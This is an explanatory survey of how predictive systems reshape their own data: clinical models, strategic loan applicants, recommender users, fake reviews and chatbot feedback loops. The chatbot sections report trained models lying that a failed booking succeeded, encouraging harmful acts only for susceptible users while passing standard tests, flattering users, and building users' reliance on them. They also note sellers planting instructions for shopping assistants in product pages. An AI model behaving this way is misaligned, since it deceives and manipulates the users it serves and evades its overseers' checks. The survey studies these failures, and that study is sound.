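The AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well a model separates patients with different outcomes. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who survived a more favourable forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

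Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with incurable cancer. A hospital has been treating everyone but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

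Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. With radiotherapy for everyone, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow-growing tumours, but without it, only 20 patients with fast-growing tumours live that long. For a model that sorts patients into two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares:

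AUC = ½ × (share of survivors with slow-growing tumours + share of deaths with fast-growing tumours)

This is ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60 before the change and ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71 afterwards. The model now separates the two groups better because 20 more patients died in the group with the worse forecast.

When a model helps patients, its AUC can fall. Suppose the 100 flagged patients from earlier, 40 of whom would die untreated, are joined by 100 unflagged patients, 10 of whom die. Without treatment, the AUC is 0.70. Once doctors treat the flagged patients and save 20 of them, it falls to 0.60. A hospital that judged both models by the change in AUC would drop this one and keep the earlier one, which led to 20 extra deaths.

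Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC implies under each policy:

| Before the model, doctors treated | With the model, they treat only | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harmful | Beneficial |
| No one | Patients with a good forecast | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Beneficial | Harmful |
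| No one | High-risk patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table holds only if the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In practice, doctors have usually treated some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to future work. They varied the size of the treatment effect in numerical experiments and found harmful models whose AUCs rose, without assuming extreme effects. These experiments used invented data, so they do not show how often this happens in hospitals.

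A different check, calibration, would have shown that something had changed in the radiotherapy example. The model forecast that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive for six months, but only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than measures such as the AUC. Even if the hospital noticed the gap, it might conclude that the model had been too optimistic and retrain it. The new model would forecast 20%, which would match the records and seem to confirm that these patients were poor candidates for radiotherapy.

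A model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it may not help patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated at both times only if, for each group of patients, the treatment stayed the same or made no difference to the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes a little too far, because a model that predicts survival could still spare patients the side effects of a treatment that was not helping them live longer.

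None of these measures compares patients' outcomes with what they would have been without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. A trial of the radiotherapy model would have found fewer six-month survivors among the patients of doctors who used it, regardless of its AUC. But trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that by the time a trial ends, changes in patients and medical practice may mean that the model needs retraining and another trial.

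## How do people steer the systems that rank and judge them?

In the hospital cases, patients' outcomes changed because a prediction changed their treatment. People can also change the data a system receives before it judges them, to get a better result. Loan applicants, music listeners, newspapers and sellers all have reasons to do this, and it can make the system's predictions better or worse.

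### A loan score that applicants can change

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour as a game. An institution publishes its rule for accepting people, and each person may then change their recorded features with some effort or expense. People make the change if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense. The institution wants its decisions to be correct for people's original features.

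Suppose a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those whose true score is above 60 would repay a loan. A loan is worth $300 to an applicant, and raising the score costs $20 a point, perhaps in fees for moving money between accounts, so applicants will pay to raise their score by anything less than 15 points. If the bank sets its cut-off at 60, everyone with a true score above 45 gets a loan, including many who will default.

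The bank can allow for this by raising the cut-off by 300/20 = 15 points, to 75. Now only applicants with true scores above 60 find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, so the bank lends to the right people again. But those with true scores between 60 and 75 must spend up to $300 to get a loan they already qualified for.

This correction works less well when some applicants pay more than others to raise their scores. Applicants who pay only $10 a point can gain almost 30 points, so they can reach a cut-off of 75 with a true score just above 45. Applicants who pay $60 a point can gain fewer than 5, so the bank rejects some who would have repaid. The score then reflects both how likely applicants are to repay and how cheaply they can manipulate it.

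Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule for a broad class of costs, if the institution knows what each change would cost. In one example, every set of features has a price, and moving between two sets costs the difference. They also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Anagnostides and colleagues have since shown that there is probably also no efficient way to find a rule that small adjustments merely cannot improve.

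### Gaming and improvement

In this model, the changes people make never affect the outcome being predicted. Someone who would have defaulted with a score of 50 will still default after raising it by 15 points. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents could respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

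Some changes that raise a person's score also affect the outcome it predicts. An applicant who pays off an expensive debt gets a better score and becomes more likely to repay a new loan. An applicant who borrows from a relative for a day, to show the bank a larger savings balance, gets a better score but is no more likely to repay.

Suppose 90 of 100 loan applicants with high savings would repay the lender, as would 50 of 100 with low savings. Then 50 people in the second group borrow money elsewhere for a day so that they appear to have high savings. If 25 of them would repay the lender, there are now 150 apparent high savers, of whom 115, or 77%, would repay. The gap in repayment rates between apparent high and low savers has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 27. A retrained model will give less weight to savings, and people who really saved will get worse terms.

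If those 50 people had instead built up real savings and become as reliable as other savers, 45 of them would repay. The repayment rate among high savers would still be 90%, and savings would predict repayment as well as before. This example assumes that having savings makes people more likely to repay. If savings predict repayment only because people with steady jobs both save and repay, even real savings will raise a person's score without reducing the risk.

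Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Institutions often respond by keeping their rules secret, as Google did with its list of flu searches. Hardt and colleagues consider this a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Regulations also sometimes require institutions to disclose their rules.

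### Listeners who choose their clicks with care

People who use a recommender usually want it to judge them correctly, but they may still hide some of their tastes. For example, someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want to hear similar ones all week. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people adjust their behaviour this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed results for 657. Each person listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay them.

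The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third group nothing about this. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so only people's beliefs about the algorithm differed.

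People who thought that likes mattered gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought that listening time mattered. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, perhaps to give the algorithm more information quickly.

Some participants may have followed a hint in the instructions, but this does not explain all of the results. The people whose instructions mentioned listening time, but not likes, gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the group with no information. They had probably assumed from the start that music services count likes, and gave fewer once they thought this one did not.

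Other results fit less well with the idea that people were planning ahead. If they were, the information about likes should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. The promise of recommendations may also have made people more attentive in general.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they try to influence recommendations on the services they normally use. Some browse privately or keep separate accounts for different moods. Others ignore things they like so they won't see too many of them.

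A platform that learns from such people can be misled even if their tastes never change, because their clicks under one algorithm may be a poor guide to their clicks under another. In the experiment, the data changed when the researchers described the same algorithm differently. The basic theory of retraining leaves out this effect of people's beliefs about the model.

### Users who limit what they watch

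Users may also want to protect their own opinions from a recommender. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, modelled people who do this by clicking less. They represent an opinion as a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). After someone clicks on a recommendation, their opinion becomes

next opinion = α × starting opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

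Here α and β are the weights of the starting and current opinions. If the person doesn't click, the recommendation gets no weight, and the other two weights grow in proportion until they add up to 1.

Suppose α and β are both 0.2, and someone with an opinion of −1 keeps seeing articles at +1. If they click every time, their opinion goes to 0.2, 0.44 and 0.49, and settles at 0.5, so they now mildly favour what they used to oppose. If they then stop clicking, each step halves the distance back to −1, and their opinion goes to −0.25, −0.63 and −0.81.

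Mollabagher and Naghizadeh proved that, in their model, people who gradually stop clicking return to their starting opinion. People who click less only when their opinion has drifted too far can keep the drift within a limit they choose and still use the platform. Clicking less also reduces their enjoyment, but in some cases in the model they are better off overall because they care enough about keeping their opinions.

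These results come from theory and numerical experiments, with no data from real users. The model assumes that people notice how far their opinions have moved, and that other influences pull them back once they stop clicking. The second assumption may be too optimistic. On X, for example, accounts that people followed because of the algorithm would stay in their feeds after they switched it off.

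### What creators learn from ranking

People who post content have a stronger reason to study a ranking system, because it determines how many others see their posts. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that debates about social media have neglected how ranking changes what people post. As people learn which messages spread, the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. A feed could therefore have little effect on its readers' opinions in a three-month experiment but still affect, over years, what there is to read.

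Clementson's commentary makes an argument but doesn't measure the effect. Other researchers have measured parts of the process. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used a program that detects moral outrage to study 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When the likes and shares for someone's outraged tweets doubled, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day.

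The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers rewarded. People with ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, also responded less to likes and shares. They seem to have been guided by what others in those networks were posting.

Most of this evidence is observational, but Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated version of Twitter that supported the same conclusion. The tweets do not show how much of the reward came from the ranking algorithm, because followers supply the likes but the algorithm affects how many people see a tweet and can like it.

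*From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence that the same kind of learning affects the accuracy of what users share. Users learn that attention-grabbing posts get likes even when false, and sharing such posts can become a habit, although users say in surveys that they value accurate information.

What people see in their feeds also affects what they write. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen people for six weeks. Their posts became less toxic. They also spent less time on these sites and more on others, so a platform that hid toxic content might lose engagement.

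Newspapers employ staff to make articles do well in search results and on social media. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, compared the headlines that eleven American newspapers gave the same articles in print and online. Shen scored each headline's political slant by how much it used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Shen then looked at what happened after 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content.

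In the three weeks before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with an extra 0.71 points of difference between that headline and the newspaper's Facebook post. In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41. With four weeks on each side, the drop was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.46. Views per post fell by 27%, but the share of viewers who commented or shared hardly changed, which suggests that the algorithm had changed rather than readers' tastes.

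Shen concludes that newspapers put less effort into rewriting political headlines once Facebook rewarded them less for it. The result shows that online headlines followed the print versions more closely, which does not necessarily make them more neutral. The slant score is also crude. It rates a *New York Times* headline about repealing the "Affordable Care Act" as left-leaning, but the print version, about dismantling "the Care Act", as neutral. An editor might have used the law's full name online because people search for it.

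Shen also estimates that about 90% of the slant newspapers add online would disappear if Facebook's algorithm stopped giving slant extra weight. This figure comes from simulating a model of what readers, newspapers and the platform want, so it is much less certain than the change in headlines.

Some people seem to resist the incentive. *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) analysed over 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 US congressional elections. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. But candidates mainly discussed the subjects voters cared about most, and those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

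Ramaswamy and Bailey found that this was partly because repeated tweets on divisive subjects brought smaller and smaller gains. They also suggest that candidates stay close to voters' priorities because voters can hold them to account. They studied which subjects candidates chose, while Brady and colleagues measured tone, so both could be right. A candidate might keep talking about health care, but more angrily. Clementson's argument is therefore plausible for some kinds of posts and posters, but nobody has shown how far ranking has changed the overall supply of content.

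### Groups that change their data together

One listener's clicks have almost no effect on a model that learns from millions of people, but a group may be able to influence it. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on "data leverage", which treats users' data as a bargaining tool. Users can withhold their data in a "data strike" or agree to all change it in the same way.

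*Sync or Sink* (2025) describes the data that a model then learns from as a mixture:

training data = s × the group's changed data + (1 − s) × everyone else's data

Here, s is the group's share of the data. Even a very small share can have a large effect if the model has little other evidence on the subject. If a song appears in only 20 playlists out of a million, adding it to 20 more doubles the evidence about it.

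In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who tried to promote a little-known artist by agreeing on where to add one of the artist's songs in their own playlists. They used a recommender model that a major music streaming company had made public. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which reprints the study's summary, groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about as often in the data.

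Forty times as many recommendations as other obscure songs get may still be a small number. The test also took place outside the live service. On the live service, the company might have detected the campaign, or other fans might have competed with it. Recommendations of other songs mostly stayed the same.

Competition between groups could make them much less effective. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases where a group could achieve its aim alone but became up to 75% less effective when a second group acted at the same time. *Sync or Sink* also examines groups whose members don't follow the plan exactly, which is likely when thousands of strangers try to coordinate.

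*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) shows how each group can calculate limits on its likely success from the groups' sizes and how well their goals agree, even with only partial knowledge of the other groups. The limits held for models trained on synthetic data and on US Census data that the researchers had altered in the way such groups might.

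### Fake reviews and text written for language models

Sellers can influence a model in the same way by inventing customers. Suppose a product has 20 genuine reviews that average 3.5 stars. Ten fake five-star reviews would raise its average to 4.0, and five fake one-star reviews from a rival would lower it to 3.0. If the product had 2,000 genuine reviews, it would take a hundred times as many fakes to change its average by the same amount. Fake reviews are therefore most effective for new or little-known products, where buyers also have the least other information.

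If a site ranks products by rating, fake reviews bring real sales, which bring real reviews. A bad product will then collect complaints that may correct its rating, but a mediocre one may keep its high rank, because that rank brings it sales that a better product would otherwise have made.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam in reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much income a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. For example, a spammer can easily change some of the wording, but a message meant to spread malicious software is useless without its link. Their method uses these estimates to allow for the spammer's likely changes in advance. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the estimates were partly wrong. The researchers simulated the spammers' reactions,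 so the test does not show how real spammers would have responded.

Sellers can also try to steer shopping assistants built on language models. Such an assistant may read product pages and reviews before it recommends something, and sellers write many of these pages. They can choose wording that the model tends to favour, or include text meant to instruct the model rather than inform the buyer.

The distinction between gaming and improvement applies here too. A seller who adds a tent's missing weight to its page helps the assistant make a better recommendation, while one who adds only flattering words just improves the tent's chances of being chosen. Rewording a page takes almost no effort, and in the model of Hardt and colleagues, a feature that everyone can change without effort is useless for telling good cases from bad ones. An assistant would do better to rely on evidence that is hard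 to fake, such as independent tests or the share of buyers who return a product.

### Contesting a bad system or corrupting a good one

Fans who promote a neglected artist can correct a fault that the feedback loop has caused. In the simulated cities, for example, a group of regular customers could have brought a forgotten restaurant back into the training data by deliberately going there. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* presents such action as a complement to regulation and companies' design choices.

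Fake reviews use the same weakness to put false information into the data. Many cases fall between the two. Fans who add a song to playlists where it doesn't belong are real people with a real preference, but they give the model misleading data about which songs go together. Other listeners may then hear a song they don't want. This harm seems to have been small in Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's test, which had only one group of fans, but it could be much larger if every artist's fans did the same.

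A platform that tries to stop manipulation may also silence legitimate protest. A filter that removes coordinated changes would catch a boycott as well as a batch of fake reviews. *Crowding Out The Noise* considers collective action against models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The limit protects individuals, but it could also make it harder for a small group to influence the model. Keeping a system's rules secret has a similar drawback, because it hides them from people the system has misjudged as well as from people who want to cheat.

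Sellers also have a stronger incentive to act than most users do. A seller keeps the profit from a fake review, while users who improve a recommender share the benefit with everyone who did nothing, so many will leave the work to others. A platform can reduce this imbalance by making false data more expensive to supply than honest data. If it accepts reviews only from people who have bought the product, a seller must pay for a purchase to post each fake review, while a dissatisfied customer can still complain at no extra cost.

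## Do chatbots create the same feedback loops?

Fans and sellers change a system's data on purpose. Chatbot users can do it just by talking and occasionally clicking a thumbs-up. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict text from huge collections of writing and then goes through further training to make its answers useful. This can create three feedback loops:

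- Users rate answers, and developers train the model on the ratings.
- Answers change what users believe, and users bring those beliefs to later conversations and ratings.
- People publish text that a model wrote, and developers collect it to train later models.

Only the first loop has clearly changed a commercial product. Researchers have studied the second mainly in laboratory experiments, and the third mainly by training models on their own output.

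### When users reward agreement

Developers often use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, rewarding the model based on one or more scores for each answer. If users' ratings are part of the score, training reinforces anything that earns approval, including agreement with a user who is wrong. Sycophancy is researchers' term for this tendency to agree and flatter.

Suppose a user confidently states something false. A correction gets a thumbs-up 50% of the time, while agreement gets one 80% of the time. The reward also includes an accuracy score, which is 1 for the correction and 0 for agreement. If accuracy has weight w and approval has the remaining weight, the average rewards are

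correction: w + 0.5(1 − w)

agreement: 0.8(1 − w)

The correction scores higher than agreement when w = 0.3 (0.65 to 0.56), but lower when w = 0.2 (0.60 to 0.64). A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if users' ratings stay the same.

OpenAI described a similar shift in GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had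 "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company published no test of the ratings alone, so how much they contributed to the problem is unknown.

Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. User approval had therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether it was good enough. The testers' concern was the closest thing to a check that did not depend on user approval.

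### Models that single out susceptible users

A model can learn harmful behaviour even if very few users reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on simulated users' ratings. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model rated them as a user might, and training favoured the kinds of answers that got high ratings.

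When all the simulated users gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool and gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement to use drugs, steal or commit violence, and the model learned to provide it.

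Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the second setting susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this because it gets more approval than treating all users alike. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve of encouragement and the other 980 approve of sensible advice. Encouraging everyone gets 20 approvals and advising everyone sensibly gets 980, but a model that can tell the two groups apart and respond to each accordingly gets all 1,000.

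The susceptible users in the main experiment had descriptions that implied they were gullible, which made them easy to recognise. But the result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. When 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect it, since the model's scores were the same as before training.

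The researchers tried two remedies. First, they had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Second, they mixed in standard safety data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training data.

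No real person took part in these experiments, so they do not show how many users would give such ratings. Developers also pay people to rate answers, and a model usually has no information about these raters. It could still learn what pleases them on average, but it could not tailor its behaviour to an individual rater's weaknesses.

### How strongly do people reward agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human judgements in which people chose between answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. It matched human judges about 92% of the time on whether the agreement was appropriate. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

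| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People only slightly preferred agreeable answers, and often did so when the user was right. But the collections differed sharply when a user made an unjustified moral claim or misjudged a dispute with someone. In those cases, Chatbot Arena raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. So whether training rewards sycophancy can depend on who the raters are and what instructions they receive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on these judgements.

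Developers also use language models as raters, and these can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% with guides that favoured the opposite values. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had mixed results.

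Ratings may also fail to reward accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how often GPT-5.4-mini, given different instructions, stayed accurate when a user kept challenging its answers. It was accurate 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions, and 9% when told to put agreement first. They then had 398 people use these versions, and a mildly agreeable one, to discuss policy or improve an email. Participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the version told to put agreement first did not differ significantly from their ratings of the one with no special instructions.

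Training on these ratings would have steered the model away from accuracy. But the participants had not seen the test answers, and they might have rated the agreeable version lower if they had noticed it making an obvious mistake.

People do not always want more agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that participants found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more likely to discourage or lecture users.

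### Memory as a shorter loop

A chatbot that remembers its users can adapt to them without retraining. For example, a user expresses a view, the chatbot stores it in a profile, and its later answers support that view. The user then expresses the view more confidently.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured one step of this process, how a profile affects a chatbot's next answer. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing with a particular fictional person. Giving the models a one-paragraph profile of that person beforehand raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the profile and the message.

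The effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. The figures are not rates for today's chatbots, because real profiles may be patchier than these invented ones and developers have since released newer models. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How biased answers change people's judgements

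*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people on the second loop. The main experiments used programs simpler than chatbots, in tasks where the researchers knew the right answers.

In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as "more sad".

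The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. Suppose 53 of 100 answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones. A program trained to match as many answers as possible does best by answering "sad" every time, which turns a bias of 3 points into one of 50. The classifier did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers with a 3-point bias. When the answers were otherwise accurate, its bias stayed at 3 points.

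Fifty new participants then judged 300 groups of faces each, and saw the classifier's answer to each one after giving their own. Before they had seen any of its answers, they said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% on average once they were seeing its answers, and to 61.4% in the final block of trials. Because they answered first each time, they were not just copying the classifier.

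Three further groups of 50 saw other people's answers, or were misinformed about whose answers they were seeing:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers (points) | Effect size (standard deviations) | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 6.4 | 0.84 | 32.7% |
| Classifier | A person | 3.9 | 0.49 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 0.29 | 31.8% |
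| People | A person | 0.9 (not significant) | 0.10 | 11.3% |

People changed their answers far more often when they believed they were disagreeing with an AI, regardless of who or what had actually supplied the other answer. The lasting change in their own judgements depended on both this belief and the classifier's more biased answers.

An AI can also improve people's judgement. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. A program that overestimated by 25 points on average raised the bias in people's own estimates from 0.6 points to 2.7, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, an effect of 0.32. The two programs influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

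In a third experiment, with 100 participants, people picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which were of white men. They chose white men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. The share did not rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead.

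Together these experiments show each step of a loop, from human bias to a biased program to more biased people. But the researchers did not retrain the classifier on the answers of the people it had influenced, which would have completed the loop. They also do not know how long the effects last.

### Does chatbot advice push people further?

Chatbots give reasons as well as verdicts, which may change their effect. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and others did not.

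The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without one. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not make them diverge significantly more than people without a chatbot.

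A likely reason is that even the sycophantic answers contained facts and some opposing arguments. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. Users may also have learned to discount flattery, since choices converged more among those who used AI at least weekly.

Other experiments are less reassuring. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found in 2026 that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair conflicts with others and more trusting of the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with one designed to resist sycophancy, so the comparison cannot show whether people would have done better without a chatbot. The setting may also matter, because someone who asks about a quarrel usually gives only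 one side of it, so the chatbot has few facts it could use to disagree.

### Could a whole population lock in a false belief?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that chatbots could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence hardly changes. In the paper's mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making their own imperfect measurements. The AI learns from people's opinions and tells everyone the combined result. Each person treats that result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count their opinion twice. The AI then learns from these double-counted opinions, and the cycle repeats.

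If there are n people, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight a, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight b, then one full cycle multiplies the confidence already in the system by

n × a × b

A weight of 1 means trusting another's opinion as much as one's own. If the product is 0.9, old confidence shrinks to about half a percent of its original size after 50 cycles, and everyone learns the truth from new measurements. If the product is 1.1, old confidence grows more than a hundredfold in the same time. Early errors then outweigh all later measurements, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

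With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1, so low weights are enough for lock-in. But an AI that learns from a million people probably gives each of them very little weight. If it averages their opinions, n × a equals 1, and lock-in requires b to be above 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities an AI gains from sources other than people, could prevent lock-in.

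They then used a language model to simulate 100 people, who held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme. But the simulation introduced no new evidence, and language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a third-party website. They measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates,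 but only two of the results were statistically significant.

The downward turns fit the hypothesis, but they do not show that training on earlier users' opinions caused them, because a new version of a model differs from the old one in many ways. People may also send less varied messages without holding less varied beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the findings early-stage evidence.

### An adviser that gains from being relied on

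Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a single user in a purely theoretical model. The user's reliance, ε, is the fraction of decisions in which they follow the adviser. It changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance because people who depend on an adviser question it less.

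In Oberman's example, reliance starts at 0 and does not fade. The adviser can give its most helpful answer, or one that lowers approval by 0.1 now but raises reliance by 0.01. That increase adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, and each round counts 95% as much as the one before. Over 15 rounds, the later gains add up to 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. Over 16 rounds, they add up to 0.102, so building reliance increases total approval. A developer who tested the adviser only in 15-round sessions would not see the problem.

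This is the same incentive that can lead a recommender to give up clicks now for more clicks later. It would matter for chatbots trained on users' long-term approval, if such training works well enough. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, apparently because the training was unstable. Oberman's numbers illustrate the argument and do not come from real users.

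### When models learn from text that models wrote

In the third loop, a model's writing becomes training data for later models. Hardt notes that repeated training on generated text can make a model lose part of the range of its original data, which researchers call model collapse.

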